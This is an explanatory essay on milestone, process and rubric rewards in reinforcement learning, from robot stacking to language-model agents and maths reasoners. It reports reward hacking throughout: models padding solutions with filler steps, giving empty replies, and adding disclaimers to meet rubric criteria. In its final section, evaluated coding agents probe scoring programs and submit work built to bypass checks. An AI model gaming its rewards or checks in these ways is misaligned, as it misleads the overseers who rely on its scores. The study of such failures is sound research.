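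A skilled arm would stack the brick, since a certain reward of 90 is better than 25 for holding it. But an arm that is still learning would get more reward by holding on, and would then get little of the practice it needs to become skilled. Giving the lifting reward only once would have removed this obstacle. After the first lift, holding the brick would bring no further reward, so even a stacking attempt with a 1% chance of success would be better than none.

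Popov and colleagues don't say how they fixed this particular failure. By the same arithmetic, their full reward design might have made it worse, because it gave a reward of up to 0.5 per step, or 50 over 100 steps, for holding the brick near the place where it belonged. Yet this was the design that worked when every episode started with both bricks on the table. This is probably because an arm already holding the brick in the right place needs only a small movement to finish, so it often succeeds by chance and loses little reward by trying.

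In another failure, the arm learned to grasp the brick, which is a necessary milestone, but in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. A one-time bonus would have done no better, because the arm would have earned it for its first lift with any grip. The agent can learn to prefer a better grip only after it has had some success at stacking. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper should help, because the agent can then learn the value of a good grip before it can produce one.

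In an earlier version of the program, the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Krakovna and colleagues explain that it measured the height of the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. In the final version, the arm earns the reward when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which Popov and colleagues considered possible only if the arm was holding it.

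A one-time bonus would have given the arm no reason to keep the brick upside down after collecting the reward. But flipping the brick would still have earned as much as lifting it, and flipping is much easier, so the arm would have learned the same useless movement, which leaves the brick the wrong way up for stacking. Potential-based shaping would have kept proper stacking optimal, but its early rewards would also have drawn the arm towards flipping.

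The designer can fix this by describing the event correctly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Together, these conditions describe a finished stack. A reward for grasping can use only the first, because the arm has to lift the brick before lining it up with the other one. The designer could also check whether the fingers are touching the brick, since height is only an indirect sign of a grasp.

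Krakovna and colleagues also warn that such errors become more important as learning algorithms improve. A weak learner may never find the loophole and may settle for something closer to what the designer intended. The same reward can therefore work well with one algorithm and fail with a better one on the same task.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without any of these intermediate rewards, by running an existing controller for a random number of steps and then letting the learning agent take over. Some episodes therefore began just before the bricks came together, where an untrained agent could finish by chance, and others began much earlier. With a reward only for stacking, all the agents learned the full task within a million steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. Learning with the full set of rewards from the ordinary starting position took up to ten million steps,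 or just under ten hours.

The comparison doesn't include the work of training a controller that can do at least part of the task, perhaps using shaping rewards, or of having a person demonstrate the task. But when a controller or demonstration is available, the designer no longer needs to define a milestone that the agent might reach in the wrong way.

In simulation, the trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The simulator provides the exact position of each brick, but a real robot would need extra equipment to measure it, both for the robot's observations and for calculating the intermediate rewards.

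### One-time bonuses in longer games

Molinghen and Lenaerts ran a cleaner test of one-time bonuses in their laser-blocking game, training the same algorithm on the same map with and without them. Agents earn 1 for reaching an exit. If an agent walks into a beam of the wrong colour, the team loses 1 and the episode ends. Until the agents learn to block beams for one another, beams are mostly a source of penalties, so staying away from them seems to work well. The bonus for a first crossing gives the team an immediate reason to approach the beams, which probably helps explain why teams learned much faster with it.

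Minecraft is a much longer test. Hafner and colleagues used twelve one-time rewards there. If these were evenly spaced along an experienced player's route to a diamond, they would be about 2,000 actions apart. With γ at 0.997, a reward 2,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.25% of its value, which is still far more than the diamond alone is worth at the start of the game. The first few items are actually much closer together, so the agent can start learning from them early on.

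Rewarding only the first item of each kind also matters more in Minecraft than in a small maze. Suppose every log earned 1, the agent could chop one every 100 steps, and new milestones were 500 steps apart. Chopping logs forever would have a discounted value of about 2.9, while an endless series of new milestones would be worth only about 0.29. An agent that maximised this reward would keep chopping logs, like the boat in the lagoon. With one-time rewards, it can earn more only by obtaining a new kind of item.

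All twelve rewards are equal, so an agent that makes an iron pickaxe and never finds a diamond still collects 11 of the 12 points. This gives the agent plenty to learn from, but it makes the total reward a poor measure of success. An average of 11 could come from agents that always stop at the pickaxe, or from a mix of agents that find diamonds and agents that fail much earlier. Researchers therefore need to count diamonds separately.

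OpenAI's Dota 2 agents beat the reigning world champions in 2019, although their one-time rewards for destroying towers could have encouraged detours. Destroying all nine towers on the three roads to the enemy base would earn at least 20.25 before discounting, about four times the reward for winning. A team needs to break through along only one road, so at least 13.5 of that total comes from towers it could have left standing. On these figures alone, a team about to win might earn more by first destroying the towers on the other two roads.

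Such a detour may do little harm in Dota 2, because destroying towers also weakens the opponents, whereas the extra key in the 4-Door maze was useful only for earning the bonus. In a competitive game, a team that delays winning also risks losing. The agents' success shows that agents trained with large optional bonuses can play very well, but not how much the bonuses helped.

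## Do milestone rewards help language-model agents?

Milestone rewards have helped language-model agents in several experiments, but by less than the headline figures suggest. In one experiment with website tasks, they raised an agent's success rate from about 35% to 43%. The benefit depends heavily on which events count as milestones and how large the bonuses are. An agent that can already finish some of its tasks may learn about as well from a reward for success alone.

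### One score for dozens of actions

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions the model writes and shows it the results. On a website, the model reads an instruction and the current page, then writes an action such as clicking a link or typing into a search box. It may take dozens of actions before it stops, and it usually gets a single score for success or failure.

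GRPO, a popular training method, has the model attempt the same task several times. It measures how far each attempt's score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and gives that number as credit to every action in the attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets a credit of about 1.7, and every action in the other six gets about −0.6. If all eight fail, every action gets zero and the model learns nothing from them.

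A mistake at the end of an attempt therefore counts against all the good actions before it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this effect on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding an object and heating it. Of the actions that the model took from the same state in more than one attempt, over 40% at the peak got positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. Such contradictions average out over many attempts, but they slow learning. After 150 rounds of GRPO training, 39% of attempts still reached at least one milestone without completing the task, and these attempts scored the same as those that achieved nothing.

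### Choosing and checking the milestones

In a grid world, a designer can list the keys and doors as milestones. Websites and household tasks vary much more, and three research teams have found different ways to identify milestones for them.

BEACON, a method by Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses handwritten rules to detect milestones. In ALFWorld, it searches the environment's text responses for signs that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it checks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the product it should buy.

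*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a Google DeepMind method in which a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into milestones, or subgoals, typically four. For example, the subgoals for finding an invoice's total are to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and find the total. Gemini also checks which subgoals the agent has completed.

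*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from the agent's own attempts. It compares eight attempts at the same task and picks out states that successful attempts passed through. It also identifies traps, which are states that only failed attempts reached and that recur within or across those attempts.

| Method | Who chooses the milestones | Who checks them | What earns credit |
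|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Researchers | A program with hand-written rules | Actions leading up to a milestone |
| MiRA | A larger language model | The same model | A rise in predicted progress |
| MileGPO | A program that compares attempts | The same program, using the attempts' results | Moving towards a milestone and not towards a trap |

Subgoals written by a model can be plausible without being necessary. Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested theirs by comparing completed subgoals with final success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal. The researchers explain that agents sometimes found another valid route, which would make some subgoals optional. The checker may also have missed some completed subgoals.

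The share of subgoals completed was still a useful measure of progress. When a successful attempt and a failed one are picked at random, the successful one has the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. However, the attempts came from an agent that MiRA had already trained to complete such subgoals. The share could be a weaker sign of success at the start of training, when an agent most needs guidance.

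Wang, Yan and colleagues tested whether the choice of milestones matters by replacing BEACON's milestones with five arbitrary points in each attempt. The agent then succeeded on 74.2% of ALFWorld tasks, barely more than the 72.8% it achieved with GRPO and far below the 91.4% with the real milestones. Ignoring a random half of the real milestones did much less harm. The agent still succeeded on 82.8% of tasks, which suggests that a designer who misses some milestones can still get much of the benefit.

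Inferring milestones from successful attempts is risky because those attempts also contain irrelevant steps. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts, and it opens a certain drawer in both successes but also in five of the six failures. It succeeds in 29% of the attempts where it opens the drawer, hardly better than the overall rate of 25%. If it picks up a certain cup in both successes and none of the failures, picking up the cup is a much more promising milestone. The simplest version of MileGPO gives every milestone it selects equal weight, however strong the evidence for it is.

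Qian and colleagues compared several versions of MileGPO with GraphGPO, the milestone-free method it builds on. GraphGPO merges the attempts into a map of states and gives more credit to actions that lead to states fewer steps from success. Two actions from the same state often receive equal credit, as 54% of such pairs did in ALFWorld and 73% in WebShop. Milestones are meant to break these ties.

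| Version | Success on unseen ALFWorld tasks | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, without milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by reliability | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Reliability weights and local checks | 94.6% | 78.6% |

With equal weights, milestones made the agent slightly worse on ALFWorld, and the difference on WebShop is too small to interpret. Reliability weights favour states that many successful attempts and few failed attempts visited, but with these weights the ALFWorld score was still below GraphGPO's. The largest improvement on ALFWorld came from the local checks, which test whether the step into each milestone brought the agent closer to success and whether it worked out better than the other actions the agent tried from the same state. The program raises the weight of milestones that pass and can lower the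 weight of the rest.

The advantage on WebShop is less certain than the table suggests. The GraphGPO paper reported a success rate of 78.7%, about the same as the full version of MileGPO, but Qian and colleagues got only 74.8% when they ran GraphGPO themselves. They averaged most results over three random testing seeds, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the agents again.

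### How much do the milestones add?

In MiRA's main result, the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, though most of that gain was unrelated to milestones. The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites.

| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None for these tasks | 6.4% |
| Imitation of successful examples | 30.9% |
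| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without the milestone bonus | about 35% |
| Imitation, then MiRA with the milestone bonus | 43.0% |

Imitation accounts for 24.5 of the 36.6 percentage points, and the milestone bonus for about 8. The third row is the most informative comparison because it differs from full MiRA only in lacking the bonus. Its result is an average over three runs.

A comparison with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only success, gives a similar result. The paper's abstract lists WebRL at 38.4%, but that figure doesn't appear in the results table, which lists 35.1% with the same Gemma model and 38.8% with Llama 3.1. The fair comparison is therefore 43.0% against 35.1%, a difference of 13 tasks out of 165. With so few tasks, the true benefit could be considerably larger or smaller.

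The benefit also varied between websites. MiRA beat WebRL by 57% to 43% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and by 54% to 40% on the administration pages of an online shop. On map tasks, both methods succeeded 31% of the time. DigiRL, another method without milestone rewards, succeeded 35% of the time, a difference of only one task.

MiRA gives credit in smaller steps than an ordinary milestone reward. A second network, also based on Gemma, predicts the agent's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained it on successful attempts, interpolating progress linearly between subgoals. In their example, an agent completes the first of three subgoals on step 2 and the second on step 4, and finishes on step 9. Its progress is 0.33 at step 2 and 0.67 at step 4, then rises evenly to 1 at step 9.

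After each action, the agent receives 0.3 times the increase in predicted progress. If the predictions match the example, it earns 0.05 for each of the first four actions and 0.02 for each of the last five, for a total of 0.3. It also earns 1 for completing the task. The reward for progress is a form of process reward, which scores each step of a language model's work.

The bonus seems to have helped mainly by keeping agents from getting stuck. After imitation alone, about 33% of the agent's attempts ended in repeated actions that got nowhere. WebRL reduced this to about 25% and MiRA to about 21%. However, the MiRA agent stopped at the wrong point or gave a wrong answer in about 31% of its attempts, a higher share than before training.

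Subgoals can also help without any reward. Wang, Gooding and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals while it worked and had it review its progress before acting. Its success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.0% to 32.1% with no further training. The gain was similar to that from MiRA's bonus, although the model was different. Telling a language-model agent its milestones may be an easier alternative to rewarding it for reaching them.

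BEACON's gain over GRPO is larger, almost 19 percentage points on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If BEACON gives the action that completes a milestone a credit of 1, the action before it gets 0.95, the one before that gets 0.95², and so on back to the previous milestone. BEACON then subtracts the average credit per action among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

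Suppose one attempt reaches a milestone in four steps and another in twelve. The average credit per action is 0.93 in the short attempt and 0.77 in the long one, so the program subtracts the midpoint, 0.85, from each action's credit. This leaves the first action with about 0.01 in the short attempt and −0.28 in the long one. BEACON therefore favours reaching a milestone quickly, whether or not the agent goes on to complete the task.

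The researchers also tried giving credit only to the action that completes the milestone, which is close to an ordinary milestone reward.

| Credit for milestones | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Only for the action that completes one | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal for all actions leading up to one | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Rising towards the milestone (BEACON) | 91.4% | 75.6% |

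Rewarding only the final action produced less than half of BEACON's improvement. The rest came from spreading credit over earlier actions, which fits the idea that milestone rewards help partly by reducing the number of steps credit has to travel back.

Giving every action equal credit did no better than GRPO on ALFWorld. A simple explanation seems to follow from BEACON's formula, which subtracts the average credit. If every action gets the same credit, the subtraction leaves zero, so the milestone term disappears and BEACON becomes GRPO. Wang, Yan and colleagues instead suggest that equal credit misleads the agent by treating important and unimportant actions alike.

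On WebShop, though, the equal-credit version scored 7 points higher than GRPO. If the program follows the published formula, the two should differ only by chance. Chance could produce a difference this large because the researchers used one random seed and tested each agent on 128 episodes. The WebShop improvement from 56.8% to 62.1% could therefore also be chance, but BEACON's full gain is too large to dismiss as chance.

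Some of that gain may come from faster learning rather than a higher limit on what the agent can learn. BEACON reached a 60% success rate on ALFWorld after about 50 rounds of training, while GRPO needed about 120. The researchers stopped training after 150 rounds, and GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state without using milestones, scored 86.1%. When Qian and colleagues trained GiGPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 300 rounds, it scored 92.1% on familiar kinds of tasks and 90.2% on unseen ones. The two teams used different time limits and test procedures, but longer training seems to close much of the gap.

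In theory, milestones should help most on long tasks, and BEACON's results are consistent with this. On the longest ALFWorld tasks, BEACON scored 92.9% and GRPO scored 53.5%. But these figures are identical to the scores for a single kind of task, in which the agent has to find two objects. With 128 episodes spread across six kinds of task, 92.9% probably means 13 successes out of 14 or 26 out of 28. The advantage on long tasks is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few episodes of one kind of task.

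### Does the bonus distract from the task?

Wang, Gooding and colleagues claim that MiRA's bonus speeds up learning without biasing the agent away from completing the task. They prove in an appendix that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but MiRA's bonus doesn't have the form the proof requires. It uses P(s′) − P(s), where P is predicted progress, and leaves out the discount factor, which is 0.9 in their experiments. It also doesn't reset P to zero when an attempt ends, so a failed agent keeps its bonus for partial progress. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that practical methods of this kind lose the guarantee. The bonus could favour an approach that usually gets most of the way instead of one that completes the task slightly more often, just as the bonus for getting the key favoured snatching it in the earlier example.

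Correcting the formula alone would not restore the guarantee. MiRA also has a network that estimates the value of each state, and trains it only on whether the agent completed the task. The researchers describe this as a safeguard, but it prevents the bonus from cancelling out. Value estimates normally adjust to potential-based shaping and cancel it. Because MiRA's network is not trained on the bonus, the part of each action's credit that relies on the network's estimates still favours actions that raise predicted progress.

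The size of the bonus made a large difference. Wang, Gooding and colleagues tried five weights for it, including the 0.3 they chose for MiRA.

| Weight of the progress bonus | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

Agents did worse with a bonus weight of 0.5 or above than with no bonus. The researchers conclude that a large bonus makes the agent pursue subgoals instead of completing the task, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the bonus doesn't bias the agent. Success rates were lower than in the main experiment, so the comparison between weights is more informative than the rates themselves.

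The final success rate of 43.0% may also be slightly too high because of how the researchers chose the weight. They say they used held-out validation tasks, but all five success rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 165, the size of the test set. They may therefore have chosen the weight using the test tasks.

BEACON offers more direct evidence that milestones alone can mislead an agent. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed credit for overall success and kept only milestone credit, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. GRPO, with credit for success alone, achieved 72.8%. But on WebShop, milestone credit alone gave 67.9%, better than GRPO's 56.8%.

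The researchers' explanation is that some actions in ALFWorld achieve a milestone but lead to failure later, while progress through WebShop's pages is more closely tied to a successful purchase. The formula may be another reason. The program compares only attempts that reached a given milestone, so an attempt that misses it gets no negative milestone credit for the actions that caused the miss. Only the credit for overall success can discourage those actions.

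Qian and colleagues acknowledge that MileGPO doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same either. Like the reward that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, it gives credit for moving towards a milestone but subtracts none for moving away. The danger is smaller here because MileGPO's milestone credit for an action depends only on that action's immediate result. An action that moves away from a milestone gets no credit for a later return, and it scores worse than actions from the same state that made progress.

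### When a reward for success is enough

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether partial credit helps an agent plan trips. In the TravelPlanner environment, the agent searches for transport, accommodation and other information, then writes an itinerary. The successful examples used for imitation averaged about nine searches. A plan succeeds only if it follows common-sense rules, such as not inventing facts, and meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget.

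The agent receives its reward after finishing the plan, so these are not milestone rewards in the strict sense. But they raise the same question of whether an agent learns better when it gets credit for part of the task. The researchers compared four rewards:

- The dense reward gives credit for each rule or requirement the plan meets, with more for meeting all of them.
- The semi-sparse reward gives credit for following all the common-sense rules, for meeting all the requirements, and for doing both.
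- The sparse reward gives credit only for complete success.
- The staged reward starts out dense and becomes sparse during training.

They trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with each reward and tested them on 1,000 trips. The table shows how often the plans succeeded.

| Model size (parameters) | After imitation only | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
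| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards alone are not the best choice, and that small models benefit from a staged reward while the largest does better with a dense one. The sparse reward was never the best, but it was never more than 3.3 points behind the best. It beat the dense reward with the smallest model, and both the semi-sparse and staged rewards with the largest. With 1,000 test trips, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is about 2 points, so chance could explain most of these gaps. Differences between training runs would add more uncertainty.

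The sparse reward worked because the agents could already succeed occasionally. Before imitation, even the largest model succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so a sparse reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from. Imitation raised its success rate to 19.7%. If every trip had that same chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 83% of the time. For the smallest model, the figure would be 44%. The true figures are probably lower because some trips are harder than others, but many groups of attempts would still include a success.

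Imitation therefore provided much of the help that milestone rewards give an agent that learns from scratch. Its effect was similar to that of starting the robot arm close to the finished stack, which let the arm learn from a sparse reward.

Partial credit can also direct an agent towards the easier parts of a task, raising its partial score without completing more tasks. With the smallest model, 71.6% of plans followed all the common-sense rules under the dense reward, against 68.2% under the sparse reward, but 33.4% met all the user's requirements, against 34.7%. Both differences are small. Since the requirements were the main obstacle to success, the improvement on common-sense rules did not raise the overall success rate.

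The dense reward's drawback was clearer outside travel planning. Wu and colleagues tested the same agents on seven sets of factual questions, giving them a Wikipedia search tool. The largest model averaged 41.9% after imitation. Further training on travel planning lowered this to 36.7% with the dense reward and 38.7% with the sparse reward, but raised it slightly, to 42.9%, with the semi-sparse reward. With the smallest model, the staged reward produced the best travel plans but the lowest score on the factual questions, 16.9% compared with 21.8% for the sparse reward. The reward that works best on the training task may therefore be a poor choice for an agent that also has other tasks.

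## How do language models exploit rewards for intermediate steps?

Language models exploit rewards for intermediate steps in two main ways. If the training program adds up a score for every step, a model can pad its answer with harmless steps. If the program rewards passing a check, a model can learn to pass it without making the progress the check is meant to detect. Limiting the total reward largely prevents padding, but it doesn't help when a check accepts steps that don't make that progress.

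### Why adding up scores rewards padding

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of an answer, usually the solution to a maths problem. Suppose each step scores between 0 and 1, and the total reward is the sum of these scores plus 1 if the final answer is correct. A solution with five steps that score 0.9 each and a correct answer earns 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. A solution with eight steps that score 0.8 each and a wrong answer earns 6.4. The wrong solution earns more because it has more steps.

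When step scores are added up, a model can collect reward repeatedly, like the agent on the four-square grid that kept walking into a wall for a bonus. Discounting limited how much that bonus was worth, even if the agent collected it forever. Language-model training commonly uses a discount factor of 1 (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*), so only the maximum answer length limits the total.

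Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that rewards for intermediate steps can badly mislead a language model. To train their process reward model, they had a language model write eight continuations from each step of a solution, and they labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A sentence that merely restates the problem passes this test, because a continuation can still reach the right answer from there. The score therefore resembles a potential, and adding up the scores rewards the model for staying in a promising position, much as the robot arm was rewarded for holding its brick.

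The researchers used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step could earn up to 1. The table shows accuracy on the test problems, first when the model always picks the most likely next word, then when it picks words at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Accuracy, most likely words | Accuracy, random sampling |
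|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer and differences between scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer and differences between clipped scores | 31.4% | 28.2% |

With summed scores, accuracy fell to less than half its original level after one pass through the training problems. The model's solutions filled with short steps that did not help solve the problem, and eventually with single words and emoji. One solution earned a total of 146, so it must have had more than 140 steps. Some of its filler steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score raised the total. Normalising the scores only delayed the problem. Accuracy was 29.7% after the second pass and 12.4% after the fifth.

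### Clipped scores and differences between scores

The last three rows of the table use remedies from Gao and colleagues. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a filler step can't receive any reward. The difference method gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step receives only the reward for a correct answer.

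In the following example, a five-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step. Each credit is the sum of the step rewards from that step on, excluding the reward for a correct answer. The clipping threshold is 0.7. The last column uses the scores as potentials, with a potential of zero before the first step and after the last.

| Step | Score | Credit, summed scores | Credit, clipped scores | Credit, differences | Credit, potential-based shaping |
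|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

When the differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The total for the whole solution is therefore the first step's score of 0.9, and extra steps in the middle cannot raise it. But the two methods subtract in opposite orders, which changes what a model learns. Under potential-based shaping, the credit for a step depends only on the score before it, so a learner that uses complete returns gains nothing from the shaping.

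With the order that Gao and colleagues chose, the credit for every step but the last is that step's own score, as if the discount factor for process rewards were zero. The model therefore still learns to prefer steps that score well, and the method does not guarantee policy invariance. Oddly, the order also makes the reward for a step depend on the next step, which the model has not yet written.

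Clipping instead gives models an incentive to take fewer steps, because each step can lose reward but never gain it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, cites studies in which models exploited reward models by adding unnecessary steps or by using extremely few.

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but adding process rewards then improved accuracy only slightly over rewarding correct answers alone. On this model, the best version gained 0.9 percentage points when the model always picked its most likely next word, about one standard error on a test of 5,000 problems. Gao and colleagues compared this version with the correct-answer reward on six models of up to 7 billion parameters. The difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models picked the most likely word and from +0.4 to +1.8 when they sampled randomly. Since all six models improved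 with random sampling, the benefit is probably real but small.

### Crediting the worst step

Such collapses can also happen when people, rather than automatic methods, label the steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on steps that people had marked as right or wrong. When they added up its scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the language model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training.

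In an exploit different from padding, the model learned to plan without solving the problem. Steps that planned a solution scored well, while steps that carried it out could contain mistakes and score badly. Summing these step rewards to assign credit made planning more likely and calculation less likely.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In the example above, the first four steps would each get 0.2 and the fifth would get zero. Adding steps can never raise the lowest score, and good planning can't make up for a bad calculation. In practice, they approximate the minimum with a weighted sum in which the lowest scores count most, so the rest of the training code doesn't have to change.

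They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 problems.

| Reward | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Correct answers, checked on every problem | 48.3% |
| Worst-step credit only | 49.3% |
| Worst-step credit, with answers checked on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The methods that used step scores needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on correct answers alone. This speedup is stronger evidence for process rewards than the final scores are. Almost all of the last row's advantage over worst-step credit alone comes from one competition test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% (24 of 40 problems) to 82.5% (33 of 40). On the other four tests, the average rose from 45.4% to 46.0%. With two other base models, adding the answer checks raised the five-test average by 2 and 3 points, so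 the checks probably help somewhat.

The scores also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later. With worst-step credit alone, the model began to exploit the reward at update 270. Its step rewards rose while its accuracy fell sharply, because it had learned to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as a polite phrase with no mathematics. The process reward model reads from left to right and has no signal that nothing follows, so it scored these replies as harmless openings. Worst-step credit does not prevent this, because a solution that attempts nothing contains no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every run that relied on step scores alone. Training stayed stable when they also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems.

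The way a program compares solutions can also create an exploit. In one version, the researchers subtracted the average reward per step in the other solutions, which penalised solutions with many steps. The model learned to write its entire solution as one very long step, so the process reward model had only one step to score.

### Why DeepSeek checked only the answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, gives three reasons why the company left process reward models out of its reasoning training. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable with a process reward model, and retraining the reward model to counter it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

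DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 updates, the accuracy of its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sparse rewards work well when a model can already solve some problems before training, as this one could. In its report, DeepSeek lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts but gives no figures, and it cautions that its failure does not show they can't work.

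The length of training may explain why DeepSeek was more pessimistic about process rewards than Cheng and colleagues. Both teams used 512 solutions per update, but DeepSeek's training lasted almost 40 times as long as the exploit in *Stop Summation* took to appear. A process reward that speeds up the first 200 updates is useful in a short run, but in a long one the designer would have to switch it off or keep repairing it.

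Process rewards can also fail without being exploited. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested several designs on linear algebra and logical inference, with three sizes of model. Some used a language model as the judge, and others used rules to match the values of intermediate variables, much like a scripted milestone check. None gave a useful learning signal, and any plausible reward was specific to one kind of task.

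### Checks that pass without progress

Milestones on a fixed list avoid the padding problem if each one earns a reward only once. But a language model, as in MiRA, or a script still has to check whether the agent reached each milestone. That check can be wrong, as it was for the robot arm that flipped its brick.

The same check can be accurate before training and much less accurate during it, because the agent learns to produce more of the cases the check gets wrong. Suppose an agent reaches a milestone in 20% of its attempts, and the check wrongly passes another 5%. At first, one in five rewards is undeserved. But if the behaviour behind the wrong passes is easy to repeat, training can make it far more common than real progress.

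Recent results from training with rubrics show this happening. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model checks against a finished answer, which earns partial credit for each criterion it meets. Like the partial credit for travel plans, this credit arrives only at the end, but it too is given once for each part of the work.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of failure. The checker may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. A stronger checker reduces only the first problem. On medical questions, training with a weak checker lowered overall answer quality by 2.26 points, while training with a strong one lowered it by 0.95. Gaps in the rubric could account for much of the decline that remained with the strong checker.

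*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives more detail from what appears to be the same work, which it credits to Mahmoud and colleagues. Language models judging against the rubric found the trained model's answers better than the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, while those judging without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Human readers might have disagreed with either verdict. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used the same class of models for both kinds of judgement, which suggests that the rubric caused the difference between the verdicts.

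Criteria that rewarded answers for including something, such as a particular medical fact, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. During training, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while performance on criteria about what to leave out got worse. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, whether or not the added claims were correct. It could also meet some safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. Limiting repeated rewards would not have helped, because each criterion gave a reward only once.

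*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each round of answers on a random subset of the rubric's criteria, so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. However, if the score is the share of criteria met, a template that meets 90% of the full rubric will still score 90% on average. Dropout may make such templates harder to learn, but it doesn't make up for criteria that the designer left out of the rubric.

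These exploits are hard to detect because a wordy or flattering answer can look like a good one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately built biases into the checker and then trained models against it. Knowing the biases in advance made it possible to study how they led to reward hacking and to test an automatic detector.

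### Attempts outside training

The results so far come from training, where a successful exploit earns a reward and becomes more common. Evaluations can show only whether a finished model tries to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of language model and agent software on 20 large programming tasks, with five attempts at each. A language model then checked the records of all 1,300 attempts for signs of cheating.

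In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, such as probing the scoring program. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks, but none of these submissions earned any reward. The rates differed greatly between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting such work in 26.0% of its 200 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

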